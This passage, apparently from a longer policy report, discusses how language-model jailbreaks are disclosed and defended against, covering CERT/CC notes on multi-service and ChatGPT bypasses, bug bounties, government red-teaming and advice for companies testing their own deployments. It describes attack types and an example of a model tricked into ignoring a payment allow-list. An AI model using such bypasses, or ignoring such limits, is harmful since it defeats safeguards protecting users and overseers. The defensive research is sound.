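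The random replacement that Pasquini and colleagues tested is a limited form of mixing. It made the model harder to identify, but they did not measure whether jailbreaks became less successful. The company would also have to pay to test every model in the mix, and customers might get noticeably different answers to the same question. The case for regular replacement is stronger when each new version is safer, but then most of the benefit comes from the better model.

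### The dispute over publication

Companies can use published jailbreak test results for named versions to choose one that resists jailbreaks on the subjects they care about, and can repeat the tests in their own products. Without published results, they have to rely on the developer's description or test every candidate themselves.

An attacker can use the same results to choose a target and a method, and more detailed results help him more. He learns very little from an average success rate, but a rate for each method and subject lets him see where to start. A working prompt saves him nearly all the effort. A customer would find the prompt useful only for running tests, and the developer can receive it privately. Peng and colleagues' filter needed only one example of each kind of attack, so developers don't need anyone to publish a large collection.

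This suggests publishing the rates, the exact version and the test conditions, and sharing the prompts only with developers and trusted testers. But customers would have to trust the testers, and small companies might never get access to the prompts. MLCommons' decision to keep its prompts and attacks private has the same drawbacks.

Keeping a jailbreak private also reduces the pressure on the developer to fix it. LayerX's complaint that Anthropic had left a reported weakness open for weeks might have attracted little attention if LayerX had not made it public. A public report also lets customers decide whether to accept a weakness that a company has chosen to leave open. And since some attackers hoard jailbreaks, defenders can end up knowing less than attackers if researchers don't publish what they find.

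Publishing the details of a jailbreak is easier to justify once a company has fixed a model that runs on its own servers than when the model is open-weight, since no fix will reach every copy of an open-weight model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, points out that people who handle reports about capable open-weight models must now also account for modified copies that nobody controls. But withholding the prompt doesn't protect these models for long if other people can find it on their own copies.

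### How people report jailbreaks now

CERT/CC has handled some jailbreaks much as it handles software flaws, by telling the companies first and publishing a note later. For the jailbreaks that affected several services, it notified most of the companies on March 6, 2025 and published the note on April 25, 50 days later. X, whose chatbot Grok was also affected, had 17 days' notice. According to the note, various companies had changed their services to prevent the attack, but the only company statement it includes is from DeepSeek.

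DeepSeek described the reported problem as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's design. The note lists DeepSeek's service among those affected by the first jailbreak, yet gives its official status as "Not Affected". A customer who checked only the status could wrongly conclude that the jailbreak didn't work on the service.

CERT/CC's earlier note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), covers a single product. CERT/CC told OpenAI about the vulnerability on December 16, 2024, and published the note 45 days later, stating that OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreak. In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt for breaking its rules but still answered it.

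Neither note names a dated model version or gives a success rate. Customers can learn about a type of attack from them, but neither customers nor attackers can use them to compare versions. Leaving out these details keeps some useful information from attackers, but also makes it hard to tell whether a later version has the same weakness.

Bug bounties pay people to report jailbreaks privately. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased filters that it tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another Anthropic programme pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers. Accepted participants have to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Because these programmes pay for universal jailbreaks, one that works on only a single request or subject may earn nothing, even though it could be just what a particular attacker needs.

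Governments also test models privately. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the institute's researchers look for weaknesses and help strengthen safeguards. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led to fixes. Its American counterpart, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. The flaws partly involved conventional software, which is usually easier to fix than a model's tendency to comply.

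In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% gave no way to report a weakness and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell developers about jailbreaks, although developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it.

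UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, prepared with the National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far software security practices can help with AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies suggest principles for programmes that pay for jailbreaks and for those that collect reports of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they think the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help as disclosure does with other software.

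These programmes mostly connect a researcher with one company. *Policy Pulse* argues that universal jailbreaks need coordination between companies, and CERT/CC's list of eight services supports this. If one company announces a fix for such a jailbreak, that may prompt attackers to try the jailbreak on the other seven services.

Companies and governments also need a way to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft scale for comment. CERT/CC described two jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", even though they affected many services. They would have ranked near the top of a scale based only on the number of affected models, but perhaps near the bottom of one based only on the harm from a single answer.

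### When a company's own version has a published weakness

A company that builds a product on another developer's model usually can't retrain it and may have no control over the developer's filters. When the company learns that its version has a published weakness, it should first test the attack on its own product, with its usual system prompt, settings and filters, because the attack's success rate there may be much higher or lower than the published one.

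The company should keep a record of the test so that it can run the same test again. In *Jailbreaker*, Gupta (2026) describes how testers who copy prompts by hand lose track of which prompt produced which answer, or change the setup between tests without noticing. They may also forget to try the request without the jailbreak, and so blame the jailbreak for an answer the model would have given anyway. Gupta recommends running the same set of tests before and after every change. His employer, SpecterOps, built the tool he presents, but the advice applies to any tool.

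A few failed attempts are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, because at that rate 20 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time. After 100 straight failures, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, which might reasonably worry a company with thousands of users.

If the attack works, the company can add a filter of its own. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Indian Express that Claude has many layers of protection and that bypassing one doesn't bypass the others. An extra layer helps more if it misses different attacks from the existing ones. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 5% if they miss the same attacks. The company should therefore test the new filter on attacks that got past the old one, and check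 how many ordinary customers it blocks.

Limiting what the model knows and can do is often more reliable. The theatre with the murder mystery could leave the killer's name out of its chatbot's instructions, so that no jailbreak could reveal it. If a model can send money, the payment software should enforce the list of approved recipients. Some attacks in Uchibeke's simulated bank got a model to ignore such a list, so the model can't be the only check. These limits also work against unpublished jailbreaks, and they don't depend on which version the attacker thinks he is facing. But they don't help much if the model's text is itself harmful, as with instructions for a weapon.

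The company should also plan to replace the model, especially if it uses a dated version that the developer will soon retire. Before it has to switch, it can run its saved tests on several candidates, including models from other developers. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 suggest that a newer version isn't necessarily safer. If every candidate does worse than the current model, the company may do better to keep it behind a stricter filter for as long as the developer supports it.
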